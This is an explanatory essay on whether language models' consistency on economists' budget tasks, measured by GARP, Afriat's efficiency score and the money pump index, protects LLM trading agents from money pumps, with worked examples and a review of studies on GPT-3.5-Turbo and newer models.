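# Does consistency on one-shot budget tasks protect an AI agent from money pumps?

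## Budget tasks, money pumps and the inference between them

Economists use budget tasks to check whether a person's choices are consistent. The person receives a fixed sum, sees the prices of two goods and decides how much of each to buy, then repeats the task at other prices. Since 2023 researchers have given the same tasks to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the models' choices are often almost perfectly consistent. A money pump, an older idea from philosophy, is a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one and that leaves it with less than it could have kept for free. Falling for one is usually attributed to inconsistent preferences, so a good result on budget tasks might seem to show that a model is protected. The question is whether a model that has repeatedly divided 100 points between two goods without contradicting itself can safely be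 left to trade with strangers all day.

Some owners already let language models trade for them. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) documents two fleets of trading agents built by one laboratory. In the first, which ran for 21 days in February and March 2026, users put their own money into 3,505 vaults, and in each vault a language model traded real cryptocurrency in a market of twelve tokens. The fleet called its model 7.5 million times, or roughly a hundred times per vault per day. The second fleet traded from June to August, mostly with paper accounts of $10,000, and lost money. Such a loss is not by itself a money pump, which needs neither bad luck nor a bad forecast. A trader with perfectly consistent preferences can still lose everything by guessing wrong about prices.

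### What a budget task asks

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) told GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, to act as a human decision maker and invest 100 points in two assets. It would receive the return on only one of them, chosen with equal probability. Each round randomly set how many dollars a point in each asset would return. After 25 rounds, the researchers checked whether the model's answers were consistent with one another. They ran the same exercise with points split between money today and money in a month, between payments to oneself and to another participant, and between meat and tomatoes. They repeated each version a hundred times.

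Budget tasks score a model on whether its choices are consistent across rounds, so no single round has a right answer. A model that spends everything on tomatoes can score as well as one that buys mostly meat.

A model's choices can conflict after only two rounds. Suppose meat costs 1 point a unit, tomatoes cost 2, and the model buys 50 units of tomatoes. It could have bought 50 units of meat for half as much, so it seems to prefer the tomatoes. In another round the prices are swapped and the model buys 50 units of meat, so it now seems to prefer the meat. If more food is always better than less, no fixed preferences can explain both purchases. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) is the exact condition that rules out such conflicts, including those that run through a long chain of rounds. Economists grade departures from it with an efficiency score between 0 and 1.

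### Preferences, transitivity and utility

An agent has a preference when it ranks one thing above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes preferences from beliefs about facts and from judgments of a single thing, such as "good". Observers can see an agent's choices but cannot see its ranking directly. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice, without reference to mental states. Most economists did not go that far, but the budget task still uses his procedure of inferring the ranking from purchases.

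Preferences are transitive if an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. They are cyclic if the ranking returns to its starting point, as when an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. Only the order of the numbers matters here, so 3, 2, 1 and 300, 20, 1 describe the same preferences. No utility function can represent a cycle, because A's number would have to be larger than B's, B's larger than C's, and C's larger than A's.

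Saying that a model "maximizes a utility function" therefore means only that its choices look as if they followed such a ranking. It doesn't imply that the model feels pleasure or wants anything. Budget choices have this property exactly when they satisfy GARP, a result known as Afriat's theorem. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) uses this theorem to propose a way of testing and training language models, and warns that the ranking behind a perfect result may be a terrible one. An agent could be perfectly consistent and still have preferences that no sane investor would share.

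### One lap of a money pump

A hypothetical agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 unit of money to swap what it holds for something it prefers. It starts with A and 10 units. A trader who owns B and C makes it three offers.

| Offer | Why the agent accepts | It then holds | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | A | 10 |
| C for A, plus 1 unit | It prefers C to A | C | 9 |
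| B for C, plus 1 unit | It prefers B to C | B | 8 |
| A for B, plus 1 unit | It prefers A to B | A | 7 |

The agent has A again but is 3 units poorer. It would have kept A and all 10 units if it had refused every offer. Its tastes have not changed, so the trader can start another lap, and the agent's money runs out on the first swap of the fourth lap.

A cycle like this can arise from comparisons that each look sensible. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines an academic in 1955 with three possible contracts: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500 and assistant professor at $6,000. The academic would take a $500 pay cut to move up one title, and so prefers full to associate and associate to assistant. But the $1,000 gap between full and assistant is too large to ignore, so the academic prefers assistant to full. A dean who charges $20 for each change of contract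 can move the academic from full to assistant, then to associate, then back to full, collecting $60.

The pump needs some conditions besides the cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names two: the agent must be able to weigh the goods and money together, and however much it has already paid, some further sum must still be worth paying for the next swap. An agent that gives up after losing 3 units limits the damage to 3 units. Gustafsson, who wants to show that cyclic preferences are irrational, also requires that the agent know the whole series of offers in advance and that the trader know nothing the agent does not. (An agent that looks ahead can escape the simple version above, and Gustafsson constructs harder ones to catch it.)

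The counterpart of a money pump for beliefs is a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable at the agent's stated probabilities but together lose money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a supplement to its entry on Bayesian epistemology, gives a simple example. Someone assigns a 51 percent chance to an event happening and a 51 percent chance to it not happening. They will therefore pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it happens and 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it does not, spending $1.02 to get back exactly $1. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz treats Dutch books and money pumps as one family of arguments, in which a clever bookie who knows no more than the agent exploits a fault in the agent's beliefs or preferences. An agent doing an ordinary budget task never states a probability, so a perfect result does not directly show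 whether it is vulnerable to Dutch books.

### From a model to an agent

A language model on its own produces text in small pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws the next token at random from them. A setting called the sampling temperature controls how random the draw is. The scores depend on the context, which is all the text the model receives as input: its instructions, earlier messages, its own earlier replies, and any data someone has supplied.

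A trading agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act and then shows it the result. The marketplace simulation in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) is typical. On each turn, an agent receives a structured description of the market, reasons about it in writing and picks from a fixed set of actions, such as accepting or rejecting a proposed trade. The program then carries out the action, reports what happened and updates the agent's memory. Trades start with the two sides talking to each other.

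The subject of a budget task reads instructions, prices and perhaps its own earlier answers. By contrast, when a model decides on its two-hundredth trade, it may be reading a very different text from the one it read before its first, and its trading partners may have written some of it.

The owner cannot close the gap with better instructions alone. Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that someone who hands decisions to a model cannot specify her preferences in advance for every case it will meet. In the cases her instructions don't cover, the model's own tendencies determine how it spends her money.

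### The inference in its strongest form

Buchanan and Foster also argue that if a model's choices form a cycle, a counterparty can exploit it to systematically extract wealth from the person the model acts for. Andrews cites work by Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) to the same effect, on Dutch books and money pumps against language models. An owner would like to infer that a money pump needs a preference cycle, that a consistent set of budget choices contains no cycle, and that nobody can therefore pump a model with a perfect score.

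*There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the usual money-pump argument, which is that agents that violate a given axiom can be harmed by some set of trades or bets. The owner needs a different claim, that agents that satisfy the axiom are safe. This doesn't follow from the first, because an agent that satisfies the axiom may still be exploitable for another reason.

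For budget choices, though, the converse has some support. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) says that an arbitrageur can extract a positive sum only from cycles that strictly violate GARP. The meat and tomatoes example above shows how. A trader buys 50 units of each food in the round where it costs 1 point and sells them to the model in the round where it costs 2, spending 100 points and receiving 200. Andrews adds that once a model has passed the GARP check, no further test of the same data can show that it is irrational. This is a strong guarantee, but it covers only the recorded choices at the recorded prices.

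In betting, by comparison, the step from consistency to safety is a theorem. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved independently in 1955 that no set of bets guarantees a loss to an agent whose betting odds obey the axioms of probability. The encyclopedia's main entry on the subject, also titled *Dutch Book Arguments*, notes two limits. The proofs restrict which bets the bookie may offer, for instance to a finite number, and an agent whose odds obey the axioms may still lose to a Dutch book that exploits some other fault, such as a mismatch between its current beliefs and those it expects to hold later. If the theorem for bets needs these qualifications, the looser inference from budget tasks to trading agents probably needs more.

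### What the owner has to assume

Between 25 recorded choices and a day of trading lie at least five assumptions.

1. The score detects the cycles that matter. It can register only the contradictions that the quoted prices gave the model room to commit, among the goods that the experimenter happened to include. Andrews notes that Chen and colleagues used two goods and fairly few budgets, which was enough for their purposes, and expects such tests to have more bite in richer settings. An agent in a market of twelve tokens faces many more possible circles than a shopper with meat and tomatoes.

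2. The choices come from preferences and not from a rule fitted to the task. A model that spends half its points on each good in every round will never contradict itself, and neither will one that always puts everything on the cheaper good. Either rule could reflect a real taste. It could also be a habit that the format brings out, and then it would give no guidance when a stranger offers to swap one thing for another.

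3. Sampling noise is harmless. Chen and colleagues ran their main experiment at temperature 0, where the model gives practically the same answer every time. The agents in the marketplace simulation ran at 0.7. With randomness in the draw, an agent will now and then accept a trade that it would usually refuse, and the owner has to assume that these slips stay cheap even when the other side can repeat an offer as often as it likes.

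4. The same preferences govern other tasks and later moments. Andrews suggests giving the model one fixed role for each batch of questions and testing consistency within that role, since it is not clear that answers should agree across roles. An owner needs the wider agreement, from allocating groceries to trading tokens and from the first turn to the thousandth. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, advises against reading that much into the tests. Their results shift with the prompt, the model, its version and the domain, and Rawat would use them as diagnostics of a trained system and not as evidence of a stable utility function.

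5. Exploitation works only through cycles. A stranger might instead describe the goods falsely, or simply talk the agent into a bad price. Gustafsson can leave better-informed traders out of account, because losing to someone who knows more need not be a sign of irrationality. The owner of a trading agent loses the money either way.

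## What a budget-task efficiency score measures

How economists compute the score determines whether it detects the cycles that matter. They start with a list of rounds, each with the prices and the bundle the agent bought, which is a quantity of each good. If the goods are meat and tomatoes, the bundle (2,4) is 2 units of meat and 4 of tomatoes. At prices of (1,2), meat costs 1 per unit and tomatoes cost 2, so the bundle costs 10.

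### Revealed preference and Afriat's theorem

An agent that buys bundle x₁ at prices p₁ directly reveals a preference for x₁ over any bundle x₂ that would have cost no more at those prices, meaning p₁·x₂ ≤ p₁·x₁. The preference is strict if x₂ would have cost less. A chain of direct preferences reveals an indirect one. For example, an agent that directly reveals a preference for x₁ over x₂, and for x₂ over x₃, indirectly reveals a preference for x₁ over x₃, even if it could not have afforded x₃ when it bought x₁.

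An agent violates GARP if it reveals a preference for x₁ over x₂, directly or through a chain of choices, but also buys x₂ at prices where x₁ is strictly cheaper. Buying x₂ when the two cost the same is allowed, because an agent that likes both bundles equally may buy either.

By Afriat's theorem, from 1967, a set of choices satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function makes every purchase the best the agent could afford. To find such a function, as Andrews sets out, one looks for two numbers for each round, a utility level u and a positive value of money λ, such that for every pair of rounds s and t

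u_s − u_t ≤ λ_t p_t·(x_s − x_t).

In words, the utility of the bundle from round s can exceed that of the bundle from round t by at most its extra cost at round t's prices, converted into utility. A computer can check these inequalities quickly. If a solution exists, it yields a utility function that is continuous, concave and increasing in every good, so assuming these properties places no further restriction on the choices.

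Because of the "if and only if", a GARP violation proves that no utility function of this kind fits the choices, and a pass proves that at least one does. No other test of the same rounds could then show that none fits. But usually many functions fit, and they can predict different choices in the next round. Suppose an agent with 10 to spend buys (10,0) at prices (1,2) and (0,10) at prices (2,1). A shopper who values meat and tomatoes equally would make these choices, and so would one who thinks a tomato is worth one and a half times a unit of meat. But at prices (1,1.2), the first shopper would buy only meat and the second only tomatoes.

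### Computing the score

Because GARP gives only a pass or a fail, Afriat proposed in 1973 to measure how far a set of choices is from passing. His method uses a number e between 0 and 1, and counts a purchase as revealing a preference over another bundle only if that bundle would have cost at most e times what the agent spent. Lowering e discards comparisons, starting with those where the two bundles were closest in cost. The efficiency score is the highest e up to which the remaining comparisons contain no contradiction.

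| Prices | Agent buys | It spends | The other bundle would have cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2) | (2,4) | 10 | 8 |
| (2,1) | (4,2) | 10 | 8 |

This agent bought each bundle when the other was cheaper, which violates GARP. In both rounds, the rejected bundle would have cost 80 percent of what the agent spent. When e is above 0.8, each choice implies a strict preference for the bundle bought, and the two preferences contradict each other. At 0.8 neither preference is strict, so the contradiction disappears and the score is 0.8.

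Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, give the score an exact interpretation in terms of overspending. An agent overspends in a round if it could have reached the same utility for less money. If the score is 0.8, there is a utility function under which the agent never overspent by materially more than 20 percent of its spending in any round, but under every well-behaved utility function it overspent by about that much or more in at least one. The score is therefore based on the preferences that make the agent's largest overspend as small as possible.

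### The trader behind the money pump index

*The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) proposes measuring inconsistency by the money a trader could extract from the agent instead. Like the trader who resold 50 units each of meat and tomatoes earlier, this trader knows what the agent will buy. The trader buys each bundle for 8 at the other round's prices and sells it to the agent for 10. The profit on the two bundles is 4, and the agent spends 20 in total, so the money pump index is 0.2.

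For a longer cycle, each step contributes what the agent spent minus what the next bundle in the cycle would have cost at the same prices. The index is the sum of these differences divided by the agent's total spending in the cycle. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* describes the trader as selling upgrades. At prices (1,2), the agent chose a bundle costing 10 over one costing 8, which implies that it would pay at least 2 to move from the second to the first. At prices (2,1), it would pay at least 2 to move back.

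A long list of rounds can contain many cycles, each with its own index. With 25 rounds, there are more than a trillion possible cycles of length ten alone, and computing the exact average over all violating cycles is intractable for large data sets. Researchers therefore estimate the average, look only at short cycles or report the extremes. This choice matters if an adversary can pick which cycle to exploit. In the three-round example in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, the cycles yield 25, 20 and 12.5 percent, so the average is 19 percent, but the adversary could take 25 percent.

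### A score of 0.99 and a third of the money

In the first example, the score and the index give the same figure for the share at stake, 20 percent, because the example is symmetrical. The next example is lopsided.

| Prices | Agent buys | It spends | The other bundle would have cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | (10,0) | 10 | 9.9 |
| (1,2) | (0,9.9) | 19.8 | 10 |

The agent again bought each bundle when the other was cheaper, but in the first round the saving would have been only 1 percent. Once e drops below 0.99, that comparison no longer counts, which breaks the cycle. The score is therefore 0.99, whether the agent could have saved 2 percent or 90 percent in the second round.

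The trader's profit depends on both rounds. The trader buys 10 units of meat for 10 at the second prices and sells them for 10 at the first, making no profit. The trader also buys 9.9 tomatoes for 9.9 at the first prices and sells them for 19.8 at the second, making a profit of 9.9. That is about 33 percent of the agent's total spending of 29.8.

The index is this high partly because the agent spends about twice as much in the second round. Dividing both second-round prices by 1.98 makes the agent spend 10 in each round without changing which bundles it could afford. The score stays at 0.99, but the index falls to about 25 percent. A higher tomato price in the second round raises the index. If tomatoes had cost 10 a unit in that round and the agent had still bought 9.9 of them, the score would still be 0.99, but the index would be 82 percent, or 45 percent with equal budgets.

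For a single cycle, a score of 0.99 means that at least 1 percent can be lost, not at most 1 percent. The index measures this loss as a weighted average of the savings the agent missed at each link, and one minus the score is the smallest of those savings. An average cannot be below its smallest entry, so the loss is at least one minus the score. In a larger set of choices, the same reasoning applies to the cycle that determines the score.

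Polisson and Quah's reading does not conflict with this. The agent may have preferred the 9.9 tomatoes all along and made a 1 percent slip in the first round, in which case spending 19.8 on tomatoes was not a mistake. The trader's profit is calculated as if both purchases reflected the agent's preferences. We cannot tell from two purchases which account is right, so an owner who wants a guarantee has to allow for the worse one.

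Such large gaps are probably not typical. Echenique and colleagues applied their index to two years of food purchases by 494 American households. Of these, 396 violated GARP at some point, and the index averaged about 6 percent of food spending, or $12.80 a month. The correlation between the index and one minus the efficiency score was 0.78 for cycles of two rounds, 0.63 for cycles of three and 0.52 for cycles of four. A high score is therefore some evidence of a low index, but weaker evidence when the cycles are long.

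### Exact ties and passing with a perfect score

If the agent in the lopsided example buys 10 tomatoes instead of 9.9, the score becomes a worse guide. At prices (1,1), 10 tomatoes cost exactly as much as 10 units of meat. The choices still violate GARP, because the agent bought meat when it could have bought the tomatoes, and later bought the tomatoes when the meat was half the price. But any e below 1 breaks the tie, which removes the cycle. The score is therefore a perfect 1, even though the trader makes 10 on 30. Echenique and colleagues construct a three-round case in which the score is 1 and the index is arbitrarily close to 100 percent.

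Ties are common where experimenters use round numbers. Murphy and Banerjee (2014) found that most violations had a score of 1 in three of the four studies they reviewed. The remedy is to draw prices at random from a continuous range. Andrews proves that, with probability one, an agent then scores 1 if and only if it passes GARP, provided that it spends its whole budget and that each choice depends only on that round's prices and income. A language model that can see its earlier answers may not meet the last condition, and prices rounded to a few digits are not drawn from a continuous range. The simplest safeguard is to report the GARP result alongside the score.

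A trader can still profit from an agent that passes. If the agent buys 10.01 tomatoes, they would have cost 10.01 in the first round, slightly more than the agent could spend. There is no violation, so the money pump index falls from 33 percent to zero by definition. But the trader who bought at the other round's prices would still make 10.01 on spending of 30.02, almost the same profit as before.

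Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024) also count this profit in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*. Their trader may supply the agent's bundles in any order that saves money, whether or not the agent violated GARP. An agent that allows no such trades satisfies cyclical monotonicity, a stricter condition than GARP. This condition holds exactly when the choices fit a utility function in which a unit of money has the same worth in every round. Polisson and Quah explain why an ordinary consumer need not meet it. Someone who buys 1 unit of each good at a price of 1, and 2 units of each at a price of 2, could have saved money by reversing the quantities. But the second round may have been a holiday, when a large meal was worth the higher price. This reasoning applies less to an agent that trades on behalf of an owner, because a dollar lost in one round costs the owner as much as a dollar lost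 in another. The stricter condition seems the better standard for such an agent, but the efficiency score does not test it.

### What the score means

Federico Echenique, who co-invented the money pump index, criticized the efficiency score in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (2021). Economists often describe one minus the score as the share of income the agent wasted. Echenique finds this reading questionable. He also objects to using the score to rank agents, since an agent with less stable preferences can appear more rational.

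The first set of prices above shows how that can happen. An agent whose tastes change only moderately buys (2,4) and then (4,2), and scores 0.8. Another agent, which wants only meat in the first round and only tomatoes in the second, buys (10,0) and then (0,10), and scores 1. Its tastes reversed completely, but it happened to want the cheaper good each time. Two perfectly stable shoppers would have made the same purchases in the earlier example.

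Polisson and Quah, replying to such criticism, see no difficulty in interpreting the score, and their account in terms of overspending is precise. *Just-noticeable difference as a behavioural foundation of the critical cost-efficiency* offers a psychological alternative, in which the score reflects how different two bundles must be before the agent can tell them apart. Both interpretations are clear, but neither makes the score an upper bound on what a trader can take from the agent or answers Echenique's objection to ranking agents by it.

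### What the test has no chance to catch

A high score is informative only if an inconsistent agent would probably have scored lower, which depends on the budgets. If both prices rise between two rounds and the budget stays the same, everything the agent can afford in the second round was affordable with money to spare in the first, so its choices cannot conflict. In the lopsided example, even the most inconsistent shopper would have scored at least 0.99. Any bundle that costs 19.8 at second-round prices would have cost at least 9.9 at first-round prices, so the shopper could have saved at most 1 percent of the 10 it spent in the first round.

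Economists call a test's ability to detect inconsistency its power. They usually measure it with a method Stephen Bronars introduced in 1987, which replaces the agent with one that chooses at random and counts how often it violates GARP. With a budget of 10 and the prices (1,2) and (2,1) again, a contradiction requires the agent to spend less than a third of its budget on the cheaper good in both rounds. An agent that splits its budget at random does this one time in nine, so it would pass this two-round test 89 percent of the time even though it has no preferences. The test Chen and colleagues used has 25 rounds, so it has 300 pairs of rounds and many more chances to detect such an agent.

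Random choice is an awkward benchmark, however, because it can look very consistent. When Echenique and colleagues simulated random purchases at the prices and spending levels of their 494 households, only three or four households per simulation violated GARP, whereas 396 of the real households did. There is also no agreed model of irrational behavior to use instead, and Echenique and colleagues remark that there are many more ways to be irrational than to be rational.

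A raw efficiency score is hard to interpret without a comparison to random choice. In *Are consumers rational?*, Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021) assume that the consumer chooses at random and accept approximate utility maximization only if the data reject that assumption. In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2025) applies a similar test to 39 language models' answers to moral questions. Only seven of the models were more consistent than 95 percent of randomized answers to the same questions.

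The number of goods also limits what a budget task can detect. With two goods, every violation of GARP includes a contradiction between just two rounds. Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock, in *Transitivity of preferences*, trace this result to a 1958 proof by Hugh Rose for a closely related axiom and a 2006 extension to GARP. A three-way cycle with no contradiction between any two rounds can therefore appear only in a task with at least three goods.

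| Round | Price of meat | Price of tomatoes | Price of bread | Agent spends 20 on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 10 meat |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 10 tomatoes |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 10 bread |

In round 1 the agent chose meat over tomatoes, although the same quantity of tomatoes would have cost only 10. In round 2 it chose tomatoes over cheaper bread, and in round 3 bread over cheaper meat. No two rounds conflict, because in each round the third food would have cost 30, more than the agent had. Together, the three choices form a cycle with a score of 0.5 and a money pump index of 50 percent. A test that offered the agent only meat and tomatoes could not have detected this cycle.

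Adding goods helps only if their prices vary enough. Cherchye and colleagues work out when pairwise checks are sufficient. They first divide each round's prices by that round's budget. Checking longer chains then adds nothing if, for any three rounds, some weighted average of two of the price lists is at least as high as the remaining one for every good, or at most as high for every good. The prices in the table fail this condition, which is why the cycle could appear. In the grocery data, also checking cycles of three and four rounds raised the number of violating households only from 395 to 396.

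### Other ways to count the same choices

Economists have proposed several alternatives to the efficiency score. *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* describes the Houtman-Maks index as the largest subset of the choices that is consistent with maximization. The index shows how many rounds must be dropped to make the rest consistent, regardless of the money involved. Mark Dean and Daniel Martin proposed the minimum cost index, which is the lowest total cost of removing revealed preferences until no cycle remains, as a share of spending. Chen and colleagues computed both, along with the money pump index, to check their main results.

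The table applies them to the two-good examples. The last row gives the profit that Lanier and colleagues' trader could make, as a share of spending.

| | (2,4), then (4,2) | (10,0), then (0,9.9) | (10,0), then (0,10) | (10,0), then (0,10.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARP | violated | violated | violated | satisfied |
| Efficiency score | 0.80 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |
| Money pump index | 20% | 33% | 33% | 0 |
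| Houtman-Maks | 1 of 2 rounds | 1 of 2 rounds | 1 of 2 rounds | 2 of 2 rounds |
| Minimum cost index | 10% | 0.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Trader's profit, any order | 20% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The minimum cost index has the same weakness as the efficiency score, since it too needs to remove only the cheapest link in a cycle. The Houtman-Maks index detects the tie but cannot distinguish a small mistake from a serious loss. The money pump index is more relevant for an owner worried about extraction, preferably calculated for the worst cycle rather than the average, with the measure in the last row as a stricter check.

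### Why the trader is hypothetical

Even the money pump index measures savings that the agent failed to make, not money that anyone took from it. Echenique and colleagues call the trader who collects these savings fictional, and they take no position on whether such traders would drive inconsistent consumers out of a market. In their story, the agent pays the posted prices and receives exactly the bundles it chose, so the trader makes it no poorer.

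The version with upgrades assumes offers that the agent never received, although it looks more like a money pump. An agent that spent 10 on one bundle when another cost 8 has not agreed to pay 2 to swap them. In a typical budget task, it never has to choose between a better bundle and keeping the points. If asked directly to pay for the exchange, it might refuse, or it might accept far worse offers than its budget choices imply.

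Lanier and colleagues prove that in the long run, a trader who knows only how often each set of prices and each purchase occurs earns as much per round as one who foresees all of them. The proof assumes that prices and purchases keep following the same random pattern, so it does not cover an agent that notices its losses and changes its behavior, or one whose trading partner persuades it to behave differently.

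The index measures one lap around a cycle, based on choices the agent made separately, so it also doesn't show whether the agent would go around again. A trader who takes 1 percent of the agent's remaining money on each lap has 63 percent of the agent's original money after a hundred laps, while a trader who takes 33 percent on the first lap and is then refused has only 33 percent.

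## How language models score on budget tasks

Chen and colleagues ran the first budget tasks on a language model in 2023, and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored close to 1 in all four domains. They also found that two changes in presentation lowered its average scores to between 0.70 and 0.91, though neither change altered what the points could buy. Later studies have tested newer models but have repeated only one of the two changes.

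### GPT-3.5-Turbo and 347 people

In each round, a point bought between 0.1 and 1 unit of either good, and the rates changed at random. Before the rounds, the researchers asked GPT comprehension questions, such as what someone would receive for putting 90 points in one asset and 10 in the other. GPT answered each question correctly in all 25 trials.

GPT passed GARP in 95 of 100 runs for risk, 89 for time, 81 for payments to oneself and another person, and 92 for food. Its average efficiency score was at least 0.997 in every domain. For comparison, the researchers randomly assigned a representative sample of 347 Americans to the standard task or one of the two altered versions, with a little over 110 people in each group. People averaged between 0.963 and 0.985 on the standard task. Averages in earlier studies of people ranged from 0.81 to 0.99.

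Simulated subjects who chose at random violated GARP 99.9 percent of the time. GPT's reported lead over them implies that their average efficiency score was about 0.72, so the useful part of the scale runs from 0.72 to 1. Both GPT and the human subjects scored near the top of that range. GPT also did better than people on the Houtman-Maks, money pump and minimum cost indices. The money pump result is the most reassuring of these for an agent's owner, because an agent can lose a lot of money despite a high efficiency score.

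Chen and colleagues also checked whether GPT responded sensibly to prices. The correlation between relative price and relative quantity was between −0.95 and −0.99, compared with −0.67 to −0.83 for people, so GPT almost always bought less of a good when it became more expensive. This check doesn't rule out every mechanical rule, because an agent that always splits its points 50-50 also gets fewer units of the more expensive good. GPT's estimated preferences are instead close to those of a shopper who divides the points in proportion to the two quoted rates. When a point buys 0.8 units of one good or 0.2 of the other, this shopper spends 80 points on the first and 20 on the second.

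The hundred GPT runs also resembled one another, more like repeated observations of one shopper than observations of a hundred different shoppers. The researchers built synthetic subjects by mixing choices from different runs, and 8 to 26 percent of these violated GARP, depending on the domain. When they mixed the choices of different people, at least 95 percent of the synthetic subjects did.

When researchers raised the sampling temperature from 0 to 0.5, GPT failed to give a valid answer 4.7 percent of the time, and at 1 it failed 9.8 percent of the time. They excluded those answers, and the remaining choices scored about as well as those at temperature 0, although some estimated preferences varied more from run to run. Telling GPT to act as a man or a woman, a child or an elderly person, or someone with more or less schooling made no significant difference either.

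### The same budgets in other words

In the standard task, the researchers quoted prices as units per point ("1 point = X units"). In the first altered version, they quoted points per unit instead ("Y points = 1 unit"), so "1 point = 0.8 dollars" became "1.25 points = 1 dollar". In the second, they replaced the free division of points with a menu of 11 bundles, spaced 10 points apart along the same budget.

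| Average efficiency score | Risk | Time | Self and other | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, standard task | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.963 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, standard task | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, points per unit | 0.901 | 0.884 | 0.698 | 0.894 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, menu of 11 | 0.843 | 0.908 | 0.871 | 0.780 |

When prices were reworded, GPT's average score for dividing money between itself and another person fell slightly below 0.72, the score for random choice. In that domain, 88 percent of runs scored below 0.9, compared with between 34 and 49 percent in the other three. By the lower bound derived earlier, a run scoring below 0.9 contains at least one cycle from which the hypothetical trader could take more than 10 percent of spending.

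GPT also largely stopped responding to prices. The correlation between price and quantity shrank to −0.05 for risk and −0.12 for time. In the division between two people it turned positive, at 0.27, so GPT tended to buy more for whichever person had become more expensive to pay. GPT still answered the comprehension questions correctly in the new wording, so difficulty with the arithmetic is not an obvious explanation. It could convert the prices when a question required it, but in the rounds it only had to give two numbers.

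Some of GPT's drop on the menu could be an artifact. A menu may leave out the bundle an agent likes best, and Chen and colleagues note that even well-behaved preferences can then violate GARP. But people chose from the same kind of menu, and their average score fell by only about 0.01, compared with 0.15 for GPT. Rewording the prices lowered the average by about 0.03 for people and again by 0.15 for GPT. The ranking therefore reversed, with people averaging about 0.95 or better on both altered versions and GPT about 0.85.

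The menu result matters for trading because a trading agent usually picks from a fixed set of actions, like the agents in the marketplace simulation described earlier, and seldom divides a budget freely. Its choices are therefore closer to the format in which GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse.

### Four models from 2024 and 2025

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, repeated the risk task and the division between two people with four newer models. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o are large models. The other two were small versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 7 billion. All four ran at their default temperatures, from 0.3 for DeepSeek to 1 for GPT-4o.

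In the basic version, the researchers asked for one round at a time and kept the earlier rounds in the context. They then tested two variations separately, one that put all 25 rounds in a single prompt and one that used a menu of 21 options. Each cell gives the average score for risk, then for the division between two people.

| Model | One round at a time | All rounds in one prompt | Menu of 21 |
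|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000, 0.994 | 0.999, 1.000 | 1.000, 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000, 0.999 | 1.000, 1.000 | 1.000, 0.994 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.953, 0.968 | 0.841, 0.756 | 0.853, 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 0.980, 0.994 | 0.739, 0.889 | 0.902, 0.916 |

The two large models scored almost perfectly in every format and did not show GPT-3.5-Turbo's weakness on menus. The small models did show it, and they scored even worse when they received all the questions at once. GPT-3.5-Turbo, though older, scored at least 0.997 in the original experiment, which Wang and colleagues classify as using this single-prompt design. An owner who picks a small model to save money on millions of calls may get one whose consistency depends on how the program batches its questions.

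Wang and colleagues also varied the temperature and the size of the hypothetical stakes. Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 had no effect on the scores, but larger stakes made Qwen less consistent. They did not vary the wording of prices, which was the change that gave GPT-3.5-Turbo its lowest score, so the four-model study does not show whether newer models have overcome the problem.

### Specialist roles

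Owners often give an agent a role, such as "you are an experienced commodities trader". Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, reports that roles can greatly reduce consistency. Wen gave OpenAI's o1-mini the role of a biotechnology expert or an economist and ran 100 sets of 25 budgets with each. The average score was 0.916 with no specialty, 0.298 for the economist and 0.127 for the biotechnology expert. Andrews cites the study as evidence that specialist roles substantially reduce compliance with GARP.

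These numbers are hard to believe. Random choice scored about 0.72 on the budgets of Chen and colleagues, which Wen's task is meant to follow, so the biotechnologist would have to be far less consistent than random choice. Wen counts 88 violations for this role. If that means 88 of the 100 runs, the other 12 each scored 1 and account for 0.12 of the 0.127 average, so the 88 averaged less than 0.01. But with the original range of prices, no agent that spends its whole budget can score below 0.1, because a unit never costs more than ten times as much in one round as in another. A scoring mistake seems more likely than such choices. Wen also gives 0.873 as the average that Chen and colleagues found for GPT, but their paper reports at least 0.997 on the standard task. Even without a specialty, o1-mini violated GARP 99 times, so the roles can't explain most of the violations.

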